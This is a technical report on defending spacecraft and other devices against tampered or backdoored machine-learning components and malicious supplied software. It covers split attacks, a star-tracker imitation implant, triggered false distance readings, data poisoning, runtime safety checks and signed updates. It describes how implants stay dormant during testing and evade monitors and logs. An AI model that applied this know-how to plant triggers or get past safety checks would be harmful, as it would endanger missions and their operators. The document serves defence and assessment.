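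When an attack is split between two components, neither contains all of it, so an assessor who reviews them only separately may miss it. Parts from the same supplier, or with drivers from the same subcontractor, therefore need a joint review as well as separate ones. SPARTA has since added this kind of split attack to its catalogue as "Component Collusion".

The researchers also built rough prototypes of some defences. A rate limiter logged a warning and stopped a component from sending after, for example, 100 messages in a short period. An access list refused subscriptions to message IDs that a component had no reason to read. A filter on requests to the operating system, which the team considered the best answer to the fifth scenario, ran into compatibility problems and never worked fully. The limiter sat inside the malicious component and the access list inside a single application, so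 a real attacker would leave both out. The prototypes show that the mechanisms can work, but the paper gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or figures for processor time and power.

*Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the docking problem. A supplied component imitated a star tracker, a camera that uses the positions of stars to determine which way a spacecraft is pointing. The component stayed inactive through testing, then later switched off the real star tracker and sent false readings in its place once per second, with status reports that listed the real device as working.

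COSMOS, the ground software, accepted the readings as genuine. Its logs recorded the commands operators sent, but not the internal command that switched off the star tracker, so an investigator couldn't have reconstructed the attack from the logs. The researchers did not test whether the false readings would turn the satellite, or how large an error that would take.

Both implants were ordinary programs in a simulator, not machine-learning models. They demonstrate a way into the system but provide no evidence about how a tampered network would behave in flight.

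An earlier study, *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (Thummala, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), did attack learning systems, in two experiments using cFS and OnAIR. In one, malicious code used a badly chosen training setting to retrain a model that predicted changes in a rocket's velocity. The model's mean squared error rose to as much as 8.8 × 10²⁵, compared with almost zero at a sensible setting. Even a crude range check would reject the resulting typical error of about nine trillion units, so a subtler change would have tested the defences better.

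In the other experiment, the code added noise to pictures from the landing of NASA's Perseverance rover before they reached a crater detector. The detector, a stand-in for the rover's real landing system, then failed to find the craters, even though the code had not changed its model. On a satellite with an unprotected software bus, any supplied component might be able to alter another component's input in this way.

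### Separation and access rules

The most important defence is to run each supplied application as a separate process. The processor's memory hardware then stops it from reading or changing the memory of other applications. Researchers have moved cFS to seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose designers proved mathematically that it isolates programs from each other. A project that can't make that move could start by running only the supplied drivers as separate processes.

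Separation takes processor time because the computer has to copy messages between processes and switch between them. If each message took an extra 20 microseconds and the bus carried 1,000 messages per second, the overhead would be 2% of one processor core. These figures are invented, but engineers can repeat the calculation with measurements from the flight computer. Retesting the rearranged software is likely to be the larger burden. Some very small processors lack the memory hardware needed for separation, so the supplied driver would need its own processor.

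The other software defences depend on keeping applications separate in memory. Otherwise, a malicious application could copy another's secret key or edit the list of what it is allowed to do.

Access rules list the message IDs that each component may publish and those it may read, and the bus blocks everything else. The camera's driver needs to publish a distance and its own status, and to read the time and its on/off command. It does not need to read battery data or command a thruster. If every application runs in its own process, the operating system can identify each message's sender for the bus without cryptography. The rules must also cover the core functions that restart applications and set the clock.

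Checking a short list takes very little processor time, but writing the lists and keeping them correct takes more work. If an entry needed only in an emergency is missing, the rules could block a vital message, so the team has to test the rules in every operating mode, including safe mode.

**Message authentication.** Cryptography becomes useful when computers exchange messages over shared wiring. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the tags. A device without the key can't produce a valid tag. SPARTA warns about hosted payloads (customers' instruments carried on somebody else's satellite) that can reach the main data bus. Authentication would stop such a payload from imitating the star tracker.

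MIL-STD-1553, a common wiring standard for spacecraft, allows at most 64 bytes of data in a message, so a 16-byte tag would take up a quarter of it. If creating and checking each tag took 40 microseconds, again an invented figure, 1,000 messages per second would use 4% of a processor core. Somebody also has to install the keys, protect them and replace them if they leak.

A valid tag proves who sent a message, but the content may still be wrong. A tampered docking camera can put a valid tag on a false distance.

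**Restricted system calls.** A program must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system, to open a file, use the network or start another program. Linux can block any call that is not on a program's list. A driver that only reads one cable and uses the software bus needs very few system calls. A suitable list would have blocked the coordination in the fifth *SpyChain* scenario.

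The filter adds little overhead, but compiling the list of permitted calls takes careful testing because rare error-handling code may need calls that never occur in normal use. *SpyChain* proposes immediately ending any process that makes a forbidden call. In an ordinary cFS installation on Linux, however, all the applications share one process, so a single forbidden call could bring down all the flight software.

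For the docking camera, the satellite builder can avoid much of this work by writing its own driver instead of using the supplier's. The driver has to read a distance from a cable, check that the number is plausible and publish it, which may take only a few hundred lines of code. The builder needs a full description of the module's output to write it, so the contract has to include one. The builder then has to distrust only the module itself, which can reach the rest of the satellite only through a cable that carries numbers.

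### Monitoring traffic and comparing sensors

A rate monitor counts the messages each component sends and raises an alarm when the number is abnormal. It needs little more than a counter for each component. It works well against a component that floods the bus, but it wouldn't have detected the false star tracker, which sent readings at the same rate as the device it replaced. A monitor that also recorded which application issued each command would have recorded a supplied part switching off the real star tracker. These records must be stored where the applications they describe can't tamper with them, and sending all of them to the ground would use scarce radio time.

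A monitor that checks its counts once per second and gives a false alarm in one check in 100,000 would still produce nearly one false alarm a day. If every alarm put the satellite into safe mode, the monitor could do more harm than an attacker.

Comparing independent sensors tests whether their data agree with the physical world. Gyroscopes measure how fast a spacecraft turns. If they show a steady 0.1° per second for a minute, the star tracker should report a change in orientation of about 6°. A change of 4° would mean one of the sensors is wrong. *Silent Subversion* recommends checks of this kind, either on board or, for satellites with little computing power, on the ground. For docking, a check on the ground would usually come too late.

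The satellite can also test the camera with its own thrusters. Suppose a trigger makes the camera report D/0.9 when the true distance is D. If the satellite slows its approach by 0.10 metres per second, the slowdown calculated from the camera's distances will be 0.11 metres per second. Detecting the difference requires predicting the thrusters' effect to within a few per cent and measuring speed to better than a centimetre per second. The test uses some fuel and only works if the trigger is active at the time.

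The table compares the defences against three attacks. It assumes that supplied applications run in separate processes and that each defence works as intended. The entries follow from how the attacks worked, and nobody has tested them.

| Defence | Two components copying telemetry, coordinating outside the bus | Component imitating the star tracker | False distance from the camera's own network |
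|---|---|---|---|
| Access rules | Limit what they can copy | Stop it | No effect |
| Message authentication | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Restricted system calls | Stop the coordination | No effect | No effect |
| Rate monitoring | Only if it covers the radio | Unlikely to notice | No effect |
| Independent sensor | No effect | Can reveal it | Can reveal it |

Only the independent sensor helps against the attack in the last column, in which the camera does only its normal job but gives a wrong answer. The satellite needs a way to stay safe when that happens.

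### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance puts a simple safety check between the thrusters and a complex controller, which may be a neural network. If a command from the controller would break a safety limit, the check changes or replaces it. Engineers then have to verify only the check and its backup controller, which are small enough to analyse thoroughly.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed this approach for satellites in a three-year programme called STARS. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven limits that such a check can enforce. They include avoiding collisions, slowing down near the target, and keeping sensitive instruments pointed away from the Sun. Others concern fuel, battery charge and temperature. Another requires a path on which the spacecraft would drift safely past its target if its thrusters failed.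 That limit can protect most of an approach, but not the last stage of docking, when the two craft are supposed to meet.

The check can intervene in two ways. A switching design hands control to the backup controller as soon as a limit is near. A filtering design keeps the main controller in charge and changes its command only as much as needed to satisfy all the limits.

For the docking camera, assume that the satellite has a mass of 12 kilograms and a thruster that pushes with 1 newton, the values used in the STARS timing tests. It can then brake at

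a = 1/12 ≈ 0.083 m/s²

If it approaches at v = 0.5 metres per second, its stopping distance is

v²/(2a) = 0.25/0.167 = 1.5 metres

A switching design with a half-metre margin would apply full braking when the gap fell to 2.0 metres. The satellite would stop 0.5 metres from the target, whatever the main controller commanded. It could then complete the docking at a few centimetres per second under a separate, stricter limit.

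A filtering design uses the same physics. For a gap d, the safety margin in speed is

h = √(2ad) − v

The satellite can still stop in time as long as h is not negative. The filter looks for the thrust closest to the requested one that satisfies

dh/dt + k·h ≥ 0

where k is a constant that the designers choose. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero. At a gap of 2 metres and a speed of 0.5 metres per second, h is 0.077 metres per second. With k = 0.5 per second, the inequality requires a braking force of at least 0.40 newtons. If a tampered controller asked for 0.2 newtons towards the target, the filter would brake with 0.40 newtons instead.

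### When the false distance reaches the safety check

So far, the controller has been the tampered part, and the check has had the correct distance. In the docking example, the controller may be sound and the camera tampered with. If the check also gets its distance from the camera, it uses the same false number as the controller and can fail to protect the satellite.

If a trigger makes the network place the points on the target too close together in the image, the switching design still switches only when the camera's distance estimate reaches 2.0 metres, even if another instrument measures the closing speed correctly.

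| Error in the spacing of the points | True gap when the camera reports 2.0 m | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 m | Stops 0.5 m from the target |
| 10% too close | 1.8 m | Stops 0.3 m from the target |
| 25% too close | 1.5 m | Stops just as it touches |
| 40% too close | 1.2 m | Hits the target at 0.22 m/s |

The half-metre margin absorbs the 10% error, so a generous margin is a simple defence against small errors. But it can't protect against errors of every size, and the buyer doesn't know how large an error the attacker chose.

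The filtering design fails in the same way. With a 40% error, a true gap of 2 metres looks like 3.3 metres. The filter would then accept any thrust of up to 0.80 newtons towards the target, so it would let the request for 0.2 newtons through unchanged. The filter's mathematics is still correct, but its guarantee is based on a gap 1.3 metres larger than the true one.

The result would be different if the check also calculated speed from the camera's distances. If the camera overstated every distance by the same proportion, the speed would be overstated too, so the satellite would seem to approach too fast and the check would brake early. This is not a reliable safeguard, because an error that grew during the approach could make the speed look too low as well.

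A similar failure has happened without an attacker. In 2005 NASA's DART spacecraft, which was supposed to approach another satellite on its own, collided with it after a series of faults. Investigators found that its collision-avoidance function relied on the same inaccurate navigation data as the rest of the spacecraft.

The remedy is to give the safety check its own distance sensor, preferably one that works differently from the camera, such as a laser or radar rangefinder. The check should act on the shorter of the two distances, so that a camera reporting too long a distance can't delay the braking. An attacker could still make the camera report too short a distance and stop the satellite unnecessarily, which could prevent docking but not cause a collision. For most missions that is preferable, although repeated stops use fuel. The rangefinder also adds mass, uses power and brings in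 another supplier to check.

The rangefinder's readings should reach the safety check over a separate cable rather than an unprotected software bus, where a supplied application could imitate them just as the component in *Silent Subversion* imitated the star tracker. If the check ran as an ordinary cFS application, another application could switch it off, which is the first abuse that Vanlyssel and colleagues demonstrated. It is much safer on a small processor of its own, placed so that every thruster command has to pass through it. Industrial plants already separate their safety equipment this way under the IEC 61511 standard.

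### Can a small satellite run the check fast enough?

In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, STARS researchers Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) measured computation time on four processors. They tested a small neural network and several filters for a satellite that inspects another satellite. They estimated that the controller would need to act no more than ten times per second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each calculation.

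The tests compared three kinds of filter. An explicit filter uses limits that engineers worked out in advance, like the braking formula above. An implicit filter predicts where the backup controller would take the satellite, over the next 20 seconds in these tests. A discrete filter calculates the satellite's state one time step ahead, which makes the mathematics harder to solve.

| Filter | Radiation-tolerant processor, network and filter: typical | Longest | Three commercial Jetson boards, filter alone: typical | Longest |
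|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.14–0.15 ms | 2.0 ms | 2.8–6.9 ms | 148 ms |
| Implicit | 0.5–5.6 ms | 9.8 ms | 5.6–35 ms | 543 ms |
| Discrete | 3.7–13 ms | 60,000 ms (cut off) | 14–36 ms | 579 ms |

"Typical" is the average of the middle half of the measurements. The Jetson boards look slow partly because they ran Python, while the radiation-tolerant processor ran C++, so the table is a poor guide to which chip is faster. But it shows that an explicit filter adds very little computation on a processor suited to space.

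The longest times matter more for safety. At 0.5 metres per second, the satellite travels 7 centimetres during a delay of 148 milliseconds and 27 centimetres during one of 543 milliseconds, which is more than half of the margin in the docking example. In 60 seconds it would travel 30 metres. Dunlap and colleagues therefore advise against using the discrete filter where an explicit one is sufficient.

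They also conclude that every explicit and implicit filter meets the 100-millisecond limit, but their tables contain exceptions. The 148-millisecond result came from an explicit filter on the Jetson Orin Nano, and the 543-millisecond result from an implicit filter on the Jetson AGX Xavier. The later summary by Hobbs and colleagues gives maximum times "well below 2 milliseconds" for most filters on both kinds of processor, which doesn't fit the Jetson measurements.

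Both exceptions occurred in tests where the satellite might already have been outside its safe limits and the filter received random commands. These tests most closely resemble having a tampered controller on board. A well-behaved network mostly proposes safe commands, so timing tests with one may never exercise the filter's hardest calculations. A team should therefore time its filter with bad commands in dangerous positions, and have the thrusters brake automatically if no answer arrives in time. Automatic braking suits a straight approach like this one, but a sudden stop near other spacecraft may need its own checks.

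There is still little evidence from orbit. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe testing a neural network that chose the pointing direction of a 6U CubeSat in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. The network kept a sensor at least 45° from the Sun, much as expected from ground tests. The team left the analysis of its runtime-assurance system to a later paper.

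BetterNet is a watchdog, a statistical model that monitors activity inside the neural network and predicts whether the network will meet its requirements. On data from the flight, its prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds. The satellite missed its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds, when it turned away to avoid the Sun. A warning of nearly six minutes would be valuable during an approach. But this was one episode with an untampered network, and a watchdog trained on normal simulations may not detect the effect of a trigger. BetterNet also needs access to the network's internal signals, which a sealed docking camera doesn't provide.

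The buyer of that camera can still test the safety check thoroughly before launch without knowing anything about the network. On a FlatSat, engineers can replace the camera's output with distances that are too long, too short, frozen or slowly drifting, and check that the satellite stops in time each time.

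## Protecting updates, ground systems and cloud services

A docking camera that passed every test before launch may run a different model a year later, because the supplier may improve the network that estimates distance and send the new version by radio. Anyone who can interfere with that update can replace a sound model with a tampered one. In its SPARTA catalogue, the Aerospace Corporation describes malicious updates in orbit as a variation on a supply-chain attack. An attacker could deliver one by compromising the radio system, the operations centre or the developers' computers.

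### One update, from the cloud to the camera

Suppose version 3.2 of the distance network is in orbit and the supplier wants to install version 3.3. A different key or account protects each step of the update.

| Step | What protects it | What a thief could do with it | What could still stop the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on rented computers | The supplier's cloud account | Change the images, labels or weights before anyone has signed anything | Tests of the finished model |
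| Cloud storage | An access token | Swap the weights between training and conversion | A hash signed when training ends |
| Conversion on the build server | The build account and the build service's key | Tamper with the file and give it a valid build record | Repeating the conversion elsewhere |
| Release | The release key | Sign any file as a genuine release | A second signature, from the satellite's builder |
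| Mission control | Operators' accounts | Send an old release, or a good one at a dangerous moment | The camera's own checks; a second operator's approval |
| Rented ground station | An account with the station's owner | Delay, block or record the update | Encryption and signatures that run from mission control to the satellite |
| Radio link | The command key | Command the satellite as its operator would | A separate release key |
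| Camera | A public key stored in the module | Nothing with a copy, but anyone who replaces the stored key can install their own files | Memory that nobody can rewrite |

The release key matters most, because the camera will install any file signed with it. The key should be kept in a hardware device that stays disconnected from the build server until the assessor has approved a particular hash. *Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* (2026) also recommends keeping keys in secure hardware. If the camera also required a signature from the satellite's builder, a thief would need both keys. The second signature would add almost no delay, since a common format uses 64 bytes, which take about 0.05 seconds to send at 9.6 kilobits per second.

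Uptane, an open design for updating cars, divides authority in a similar way. Keys that stay offline sign the software, and an online service signs the instructions that tell each car what to install. An intruder who takes over only the online service can choose which genuine files a car is told to install but can't sign new ones.

Build servers are attractive targets because they hold passwords and tokens for many other systems. Kratos, a satellite ground-systems company, describes three recent attacks involving ordinary software. In one, attackers used stolen access tokens from the Salesloft Drift chatbot service to reach data at hundreds of organisations. In another, attackers took over a maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of Axios, a widely used code library. In the third, attackers added password-stealing code to components of Trivy, a program that scans software for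 security flaws. Kratos doesn't connect any of these attacks to an altered spacecraft. But a supplier that runs a scanner on the computer that converts its models should keep signing keys and long-lived tokens where the scanner can't access them.

### Services that remain in use after launch

Retraining on images from orbit lets people influence the model without access to the supplier's computers. Someone who controls a satellite that the camera photographs could put a pattern on it, and the pattern would then enter the training data. The Aerospace Corporation warns that poisoned models are very difficult to fix, so the checks should come before training. It suggests testing whether the data are valid, looking for statistical outliers, reviewing samples by hand and running regression tests over time. The team should also keep a fixed set of test images that did not come from the field. A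 retrained network is a new release and needs the same tests as the original.

Some systems send their data to a model on someone else's computers. For example, an operator might have a cloud service examine pictures of a damaged satellite before planning an approach. The service's owner can change the model at any time, and the operator has few ways of noticing. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that a signed receipt doesn't prove that the model is unchanged, because it comes from the party whose honesty is in question. Repeating the calculation requires the model's weights, which customers of a closed service don't have. Mathematical proofs of the calculation exist, but most cover a whole-number version of the model that can give different answers from the one in use.

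Cloud companies rent out computers that can produce signed evidence of what they are running. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's and Amazon's hosted model services don't pass this evidence on to customers, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document such a feature. Adapting the existing hardware might take two or three years. Until then, a team that needs the evidence can rent one of these computers and run a downloadable model on it. With a hosted service, the team can send the same test pictures every day and compare the answers, which may reveal a changed model but not a trigger. Neither arrangement is good enough for braking, if only because the link can fail.

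On satellites that host customers' applications, a customer may update an application every week without anyone reviewing it. The customer's key should work only for files in the customer's own area, and the application should have no route to the radio's control commands. Commercial radios may not enforce the second restriction. *SatBleed* (Planta, Rederlechner and colleagues, 2026) examined three radio modules for small satellites, and none clearly separated the data it carried from the commands that control the module.

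### Flaws in radios and mission software

The same three modules had weak protection for their own software. Only one checked at start-up that its software was genuine. One of the others accepted unsigned firmware updates, and none had a fallback that would survive a deliberate attack. Planta and colleagues inferred from public recordings of satellite beacons that 28 of 64 active missions using one of the modules were vulnerable to a flaw that could expose the command key held at a ground station. They call this a lower bound, partly because they left out missions with encrypted beacons. But the number could also be lower, because the estimate assumes that operators use the vendor's ground equipment and run firmware equivalent to the April 2025 version.

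Mission software has had many flaws too. Olchawa, Starcik and colleagues (2025) found 34 vulnerabilities in seven open-source programs and presented them at the Black Hat security conference in *Burning, Trashing, Spacecraft Crashing*.

| Program | Use | Version | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenC3 COSMOS | Mission control | 6.0.0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Yamcs | Mission control | 5.8.6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
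| Open MCT | Mission-control displays | 3.1.0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| AIT-Core | Toolkit for operating instruments and small satellites | 2.5.2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| cFS | Flight software | Aquila | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| F Prime | Flight software | 3.4.3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| CryptoLib | Encryption of the radio link | 1.3.0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The demonstrations against Yamcs and COSMOS began with a phishing message to an operator, so operators shouldn't use the same computer for mission control and email. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-25371* (2025), one of the cFS flaws lets an attacker overwrite any file on the system, which would include a stored model.

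It is less clear whether all the flaws have fixes. Thomson (2025), in The Register, and Red Hot Cyber both reported that developers had fixed every one, but both articles describe the same talk, so they don't confirm each other. The most serious cFS flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 in MITRE's *CVE-2025-25373*, and an attacker can reach it over a network without logging in. In April 2026, the security company Positive Technologies still listed no fixed version in its database entry, *PT-2025-12829 · Nasa · Nasa Cfs* (2025), though the entry may be out of date. A team that uses cFS should check NASA's source code for a change that fixes the flaw, or test its own build.

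In September 2022, a developer added login code to NASA's CryptoLib that could run commands hidden in a configuration setting. An automated analyser from the security company AISLE found the flaw three years later, according to AISLE's *Command Injection in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)*. The company reported it on 19 September 2025, and version 1.4.2 fixed it on 22 September. To exploit the flaw, an attacker already needed access to the computer and influence over its settings, so it didn't give outsiders a way in by radio.

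The next release, 1.4.3, fixed more vulnerabilities. One was in code that reads incoming radio frames (OSV's *CVE-2026-21898*). Another could make the program reserve far too much memory (NVD's *CVE-2026-22026*, January 2026). Most satellites fly for years, but a team that installed the September fix had to update again within about four months.

A crash can also do lasting damage. One of the speakers, Starcik, told The Register that a single packet could restart the flight software and make a badly configured spacecraft erase its encryption keys. Before launch, engineers should restart the satellite's computer on the test bench and check that the keys survive.

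### Starting only approved software

With secure boot, a device checks each program's signature before running it. When the camera powers up, it runs a small program that the chip's maker stored permanently in the hardware. That program checks the next one, the bootloader, using a key whose hash is also fixed in the chip. The bootloader then checks the operating system. Many designs stop there and leave the model unchecked because it counts as data. The team therefore has to add the model file to what the device checks.

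The camera should install an update only if all of these hold:

- both signatures are valid
- the file's hash matches the signed one
- the signed record names this type of camera
- v > c, where v is the new version number and c is a counter that the hardware only allows to rise

The last rule prevents anyone from reinstalling old versions. The signature on version 3.1 stays valid forever, so without the counter, somebody with the command key could reinstall 3.1 to bring back a flaw that 3.2 fixed.

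The camera also needs a way to return to the previous version if an update fails. A common design has two storage areas. The camera writes version 3.3 into the unused one, restarts and waits for mission control to confirm that it works. If no confirmation arrives, a timer restarts the camera with version 3.2. The counter must not rise until mission control confirms the update, or a failed update would lock out the only working version.

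Many devices also keep a recovery copy of their software in memory that nobody can rewrite. Because this copy is never updated, it may contain flaws that later versions fixed, so it should do very little. On a satellite, it might charge the batteries, keep the antenna pointed at Earth and accept signed updates, but it shouldn't run the docking model.

Flight software rarely provides all of this. Vanlyssel and colleagues compared five frameworks and found none that fully restores a known-good state. KubOS came closest, since it can restore its current, previous or original system image. But this leaves the user data area intact, and a tampered model could be stored there. F Prime checks uploaded files for accidental corruption and relies on the underlying computer for the other protections. The documentation of the European NanoSat MO Framework doesn't mention verified start-up or protection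 against reverting to old versions.

Planta and colleagues want satellites to carry a separate supervisor that can prove it is intact and can restore everything else. They acknowledge that a supervisor able to override every system can also disable the satellite if it fails. They also suggest a timer that switches off a security feature in a controlled way when the operator loses contact. That could save a mission after a key is lost, but an attacker could also trigger the timer by jamming the radio for long enough. The Aerospace Corporation warns that many protections may be off in safe mode, when a spacecraft accepts commands it would normally refuse. Signature checks on updates should stay on in every mode.

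### Asking a device what it is running

Secure boot works inside the device, and the operator doesn't see the result. Remote attestation lets the operator ask. For the docking camera it would go like this:

1. **Challenge.** Mission control sends a fresh random number, N.
2. **Measurement.** A small trusted part of the camera hashes the software and the model.
3. **Signed reply.** The trusted part signs N together with the two hashes and the version number, using a key that never leaves the chip.
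4. **Comparison.** Mission control checks the signature and N, then compares the hashes with those of the released files.

The random number prevents an attacker from replaying a valid reply recorded earlier. A 200-byte reply takes about 0.17 seconds on the slow link, so the operator can request one before every approach.

The answer describes only the moment of measurement. Malicious software could change the model in memory a second later, or leave it alone and report an invented distance. To close this gap, a device can sign evidence, called a proof of execution, that a particular program ran from start to finish and produced a particular output.

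### A proof from a small microcontroller

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) builds such a system for cheap devices. It uses TrustZone-M, a feature of some Arm microcontrollers that divides the chip into a small Secure World, which holds keys, and a Normal World for everything else. Running the neural network in the Secure World would protect it, but the model needs 76 KB and the test board has only 64 KB of secure working memory. Running it there would also put about 35,000 lines of code beside the keys, and one bug in that code could expose the keys.

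VECODI keeps the network in the Normal World and uses the Secure World to protect it. The Secure World first checks the hashes of the code and model and locks their memory. When a signed request arrives, the Secure World turns off interrupts, the signals that let other tasks take over the processor, and opens the memory so the code can run. The code reads the camera and runs the network. The Secure World then locks the memory again, erases the working data, and signs the output together with the identities of the code and model.

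On the 110 MHz board, one inference took 1,161.76 milliseconds with protection and 1,160.93 without. Kiri and colleagues report this difference of 0.83 milliseconds as an overhead of 0.07%. Their figure excludes the 230 milliseconds needed to sign each proof, because they assume that any comparable system would also sign its results. For a device that signs nothing today, the increase is about 20%. Kiri and colleagues suggest covering several images with one proof. By the same figures, ten images per proof would reduce the increase to about 2%, though they didn't measure this.

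The Secure World needed 1,523 lines of code for all this, about 96% fewer than if it had held the network. In a short series of tests, the prototype blocked every attack, including a replayed request and attempts to read or overwrite protected memory. The team ran only one test for each kind of attack, so the result shows that the mechanisms work but is weak evidence of how well they would withstand a determined attacker.

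The design has a serious drawback for control systems because the device can't respond to anything else for more than a second while the network runs. A satellite approaching at 0.5 metres per second would travel 58 centimetres in that time, more than the half-metre safety margin in the docking example. The network therefore needs its own processor, which the docking camera has. Kiri and colleagues point to a technique that permits interrupts but haven't added it. Their model is also tiny, and nobody has shown that the approach works for a network as large as the camera's.

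The guarantee holds only if the Secure World is free of bugs and starts through secure boot, and the chip can stop other hardware from writing to protected memory. The design doesn't cover physical attacks, such as disturbing the chip's power supply to cause errors. It also assumes the model's provider is trustworthy.

That last assumption excludes many of the threats an assessor worries about. If version 3.3 contains a backdoor, attestation will correctly confirm that the camera loaded version 3.3. If the target satellite carries the trigger, the camera will produce a valid proof that the network output 22.2 metres, even though the true distance is 20 metres. A chip that changes weights on their way to the multiplier can still report the right hash. As *FlashProve-Next* notes, attestation of this kind moves trust to the chip vendor's keys, its firmware and its resistance to leaks.

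### When something looks wrong

If a satellite's camera and rangefinder readings differ by 10% during an approach, the cause could be a dirty lens, a particle strike or an attack. The satellite has to react before anyone knows which it is.

1. **Isolate the camera.** The controller stops using its distances, and mission control blocks further updates. The main radio link stays on, because the team needs it for everything that follows.

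2. **Fall back.** The satellite brakes using the rangefinder and moves to a path on which it will drift safely past the target. These first two steps have to be automatic.

3. **Preserve the evidence.** A restart would erase working memory, so the satellite should first copy the memory, logs and model file to storage that the camera can't write to. The onboard logs alone are not enough, because any cFS application can erase the event log or add entries under another application's name, as Vanlyssel and colleagues found. The team should save the ground station's recordings and the cloud provider's access logs at once, since providers often delete logs after a few weeks.

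4. **Compare with the released file.** Sending the whole model to Earth would be slow. The satellite can instead hash it in blocks of 4,096 bytes. For a model of 5.22 MB, that gives 1,275 hashes, which take about 34 seconds to send. Mission control can then request only the blocks that differ. Trusted start-up code should calculate the hashes, because compromised software could simply repeat the expected values.

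5. **Restore.** The team closes the hole that let the attacker in and replaces any keys that may have leaked, or the attacker could return the next day. It then sends a good model. If that is an older one, somebody has to sign it again under a higher version number, or the camera will refuse it.

The comparison often points to the cause. A single flipped bit suggests radiation, though an attacker can flip bits too. If thousands of blocks differ, somebody probably replaced the file or an update failed halfway. If nothing differs, restoring the same file won't help, and the team has to consider the lens, the chip, the target's appearance and a backdoor in the release itself.

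The sequence depends on the device. A satellite may be out of contact when the fault appears, so its fallback has to work for hours without help. A patient can't be without a pacemaker while engineers copy its memory, so the device should switch to a simple fixed programme that needs no model, and the clinic can collect the evidence later. In a refinery or a car on a motorway, an abrupt stop may be more dangerous than the suspected fault. The refinery may have to keep running on its independent safety equipment, and the car may have to drive to a safe place, with the model restored only once the machine has stopped.

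### Repair against risk

Any mechanism for repairing a device could also let an attacker tamper with it. Updates can also go wrong without an attacker, and Planta and colleagues report that space hardware rarely receives patches for this reason.

In August 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration announced a firmware update for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers, to fix a flaw that could let someone nearby send them commands by radio. Patients had to visit a clinic, where the pacemaker ran in a fixed backup mode for about three minutes during the update. Based on earlier updates, the company expected about 0.003% of devices to stop working altogether, or 14 if every patient had the update. Counting only that risk, the update was worthwhile for a patient if the chance of a harmful attack over the pacemaker's remaining life was above 1 in 33,000, but nobody knew that chance. The agency had no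 reports of anyone harmed through the flaw, and it advised patients to decide with their doctors.

The case for updates is much stronger for a satellite with a radio and years of service ahead. CryptoLib alone needed two rounds of fixes in four months, and a satellite that can't receive fixes keeps every flaw it launched with. The docking camera should still accept a new model only between approaches and with both signatures, and the previous version should be kept in reserve. Radio updates need more caution than camera updates, because the satellite can survive without docking but not without its radio.

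Some parts are better without updates. A pressure sensor with a 193-weight network, no radio and an independent limit on its output can store its model in read-only memory. If someone finds a flaw, a technician can replace the sensor, which will usually cost less than guarding the keys that sign updates for ten years.

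## Meeting the laws and standards

Regulators and customers usually ask a docking camera's supplier and the satellite's builder for documents rather than examine the camera themselves. Which documents they want depends on what the part goes into and where it is sold. The broadest rule is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), while most others cover a single industry.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
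|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and sellers of connected products in the EU | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Carmakers seeking approval in the EU, Japan and other countries that apply it | In force; covers all new cars in the EU since July 2024 |
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in cars | Nobody, unless a contract cites it | Published in December 2024 |
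| US connected-vehicle rule | Carmakers and importers of certain communication hardware | Software from model year 2027, hardware from model year 2030 |
| Section 524B of US device law | Makers of medical devices that can go online | In force since March 2023 |
| EASA specifications for machine learning | Applicants for European aviation approval, as guidance | First proposal published in November 2025 |
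| ECSS machine-learning handbook, for space | Nobody, unless a contract cites it | Published in November 2024 |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Act covers hardware and software whose expected use includes a direct or indirect data connection, so a camera with a single data cable qualifies. It excludes medical devices, type-approved cars, certified aviation products and anything made only for defence. It does not exclude civilian satellites, so a supplier that sells docking cameras in the EU should assume the Act applies. A company that builds a camera for its own satellite and never sells it is probably not covered.

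The supplier must write a risk assessment, describe the design, keep test reports and a software bill of materials, and normally fix vulnerabilities for at least five years. It must also take care that third-party components don't weaken the product. This applies even to free components, such as a model that somebody gives away.

This helps the buyer less than one might expect. Docking cameras are not on the Act's lists of important and critical products, so the supplier can assess its own camera and declare on its sole responsibility that it complies. The supplier also decides whether customers may see the bill of materials, although the authorities can demand it. However, if a product is meant for integration into another, its maker must give the integrator the information the integrator needs to comply with the Act. A satellite builder that sells its satellites can cite this clause when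 it asks about the model.

It is unclear whether the Act covers a model's weights. The European Union defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code", and a component as software or hardware. A file of weights does not clearly fit either definition. The bill of materials need only list top-level dependencies, so it can leave out models deeper in the supply chain. The Act also bans the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, but this does not cover a backdoor that nobody has found. However, products must protect stored data against unauthorised changes, and that includes weights. A supplier therefore has a clear duty to prevent later tampering with the model, but a much vaguer duty to check whether it has already been altered.

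The EU's AI Act is more explicit, naming the poisoning of training data and tampering with pretrained components as attacks to guard against in "high-risk" systems. A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if its declaration demonstrates the necessary level of protection. However, the high-risk categories don't mention spacecraft, and cars and aircraft mostly stay under their own laws. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted changes to the AI Act. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls them more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly provided more time.

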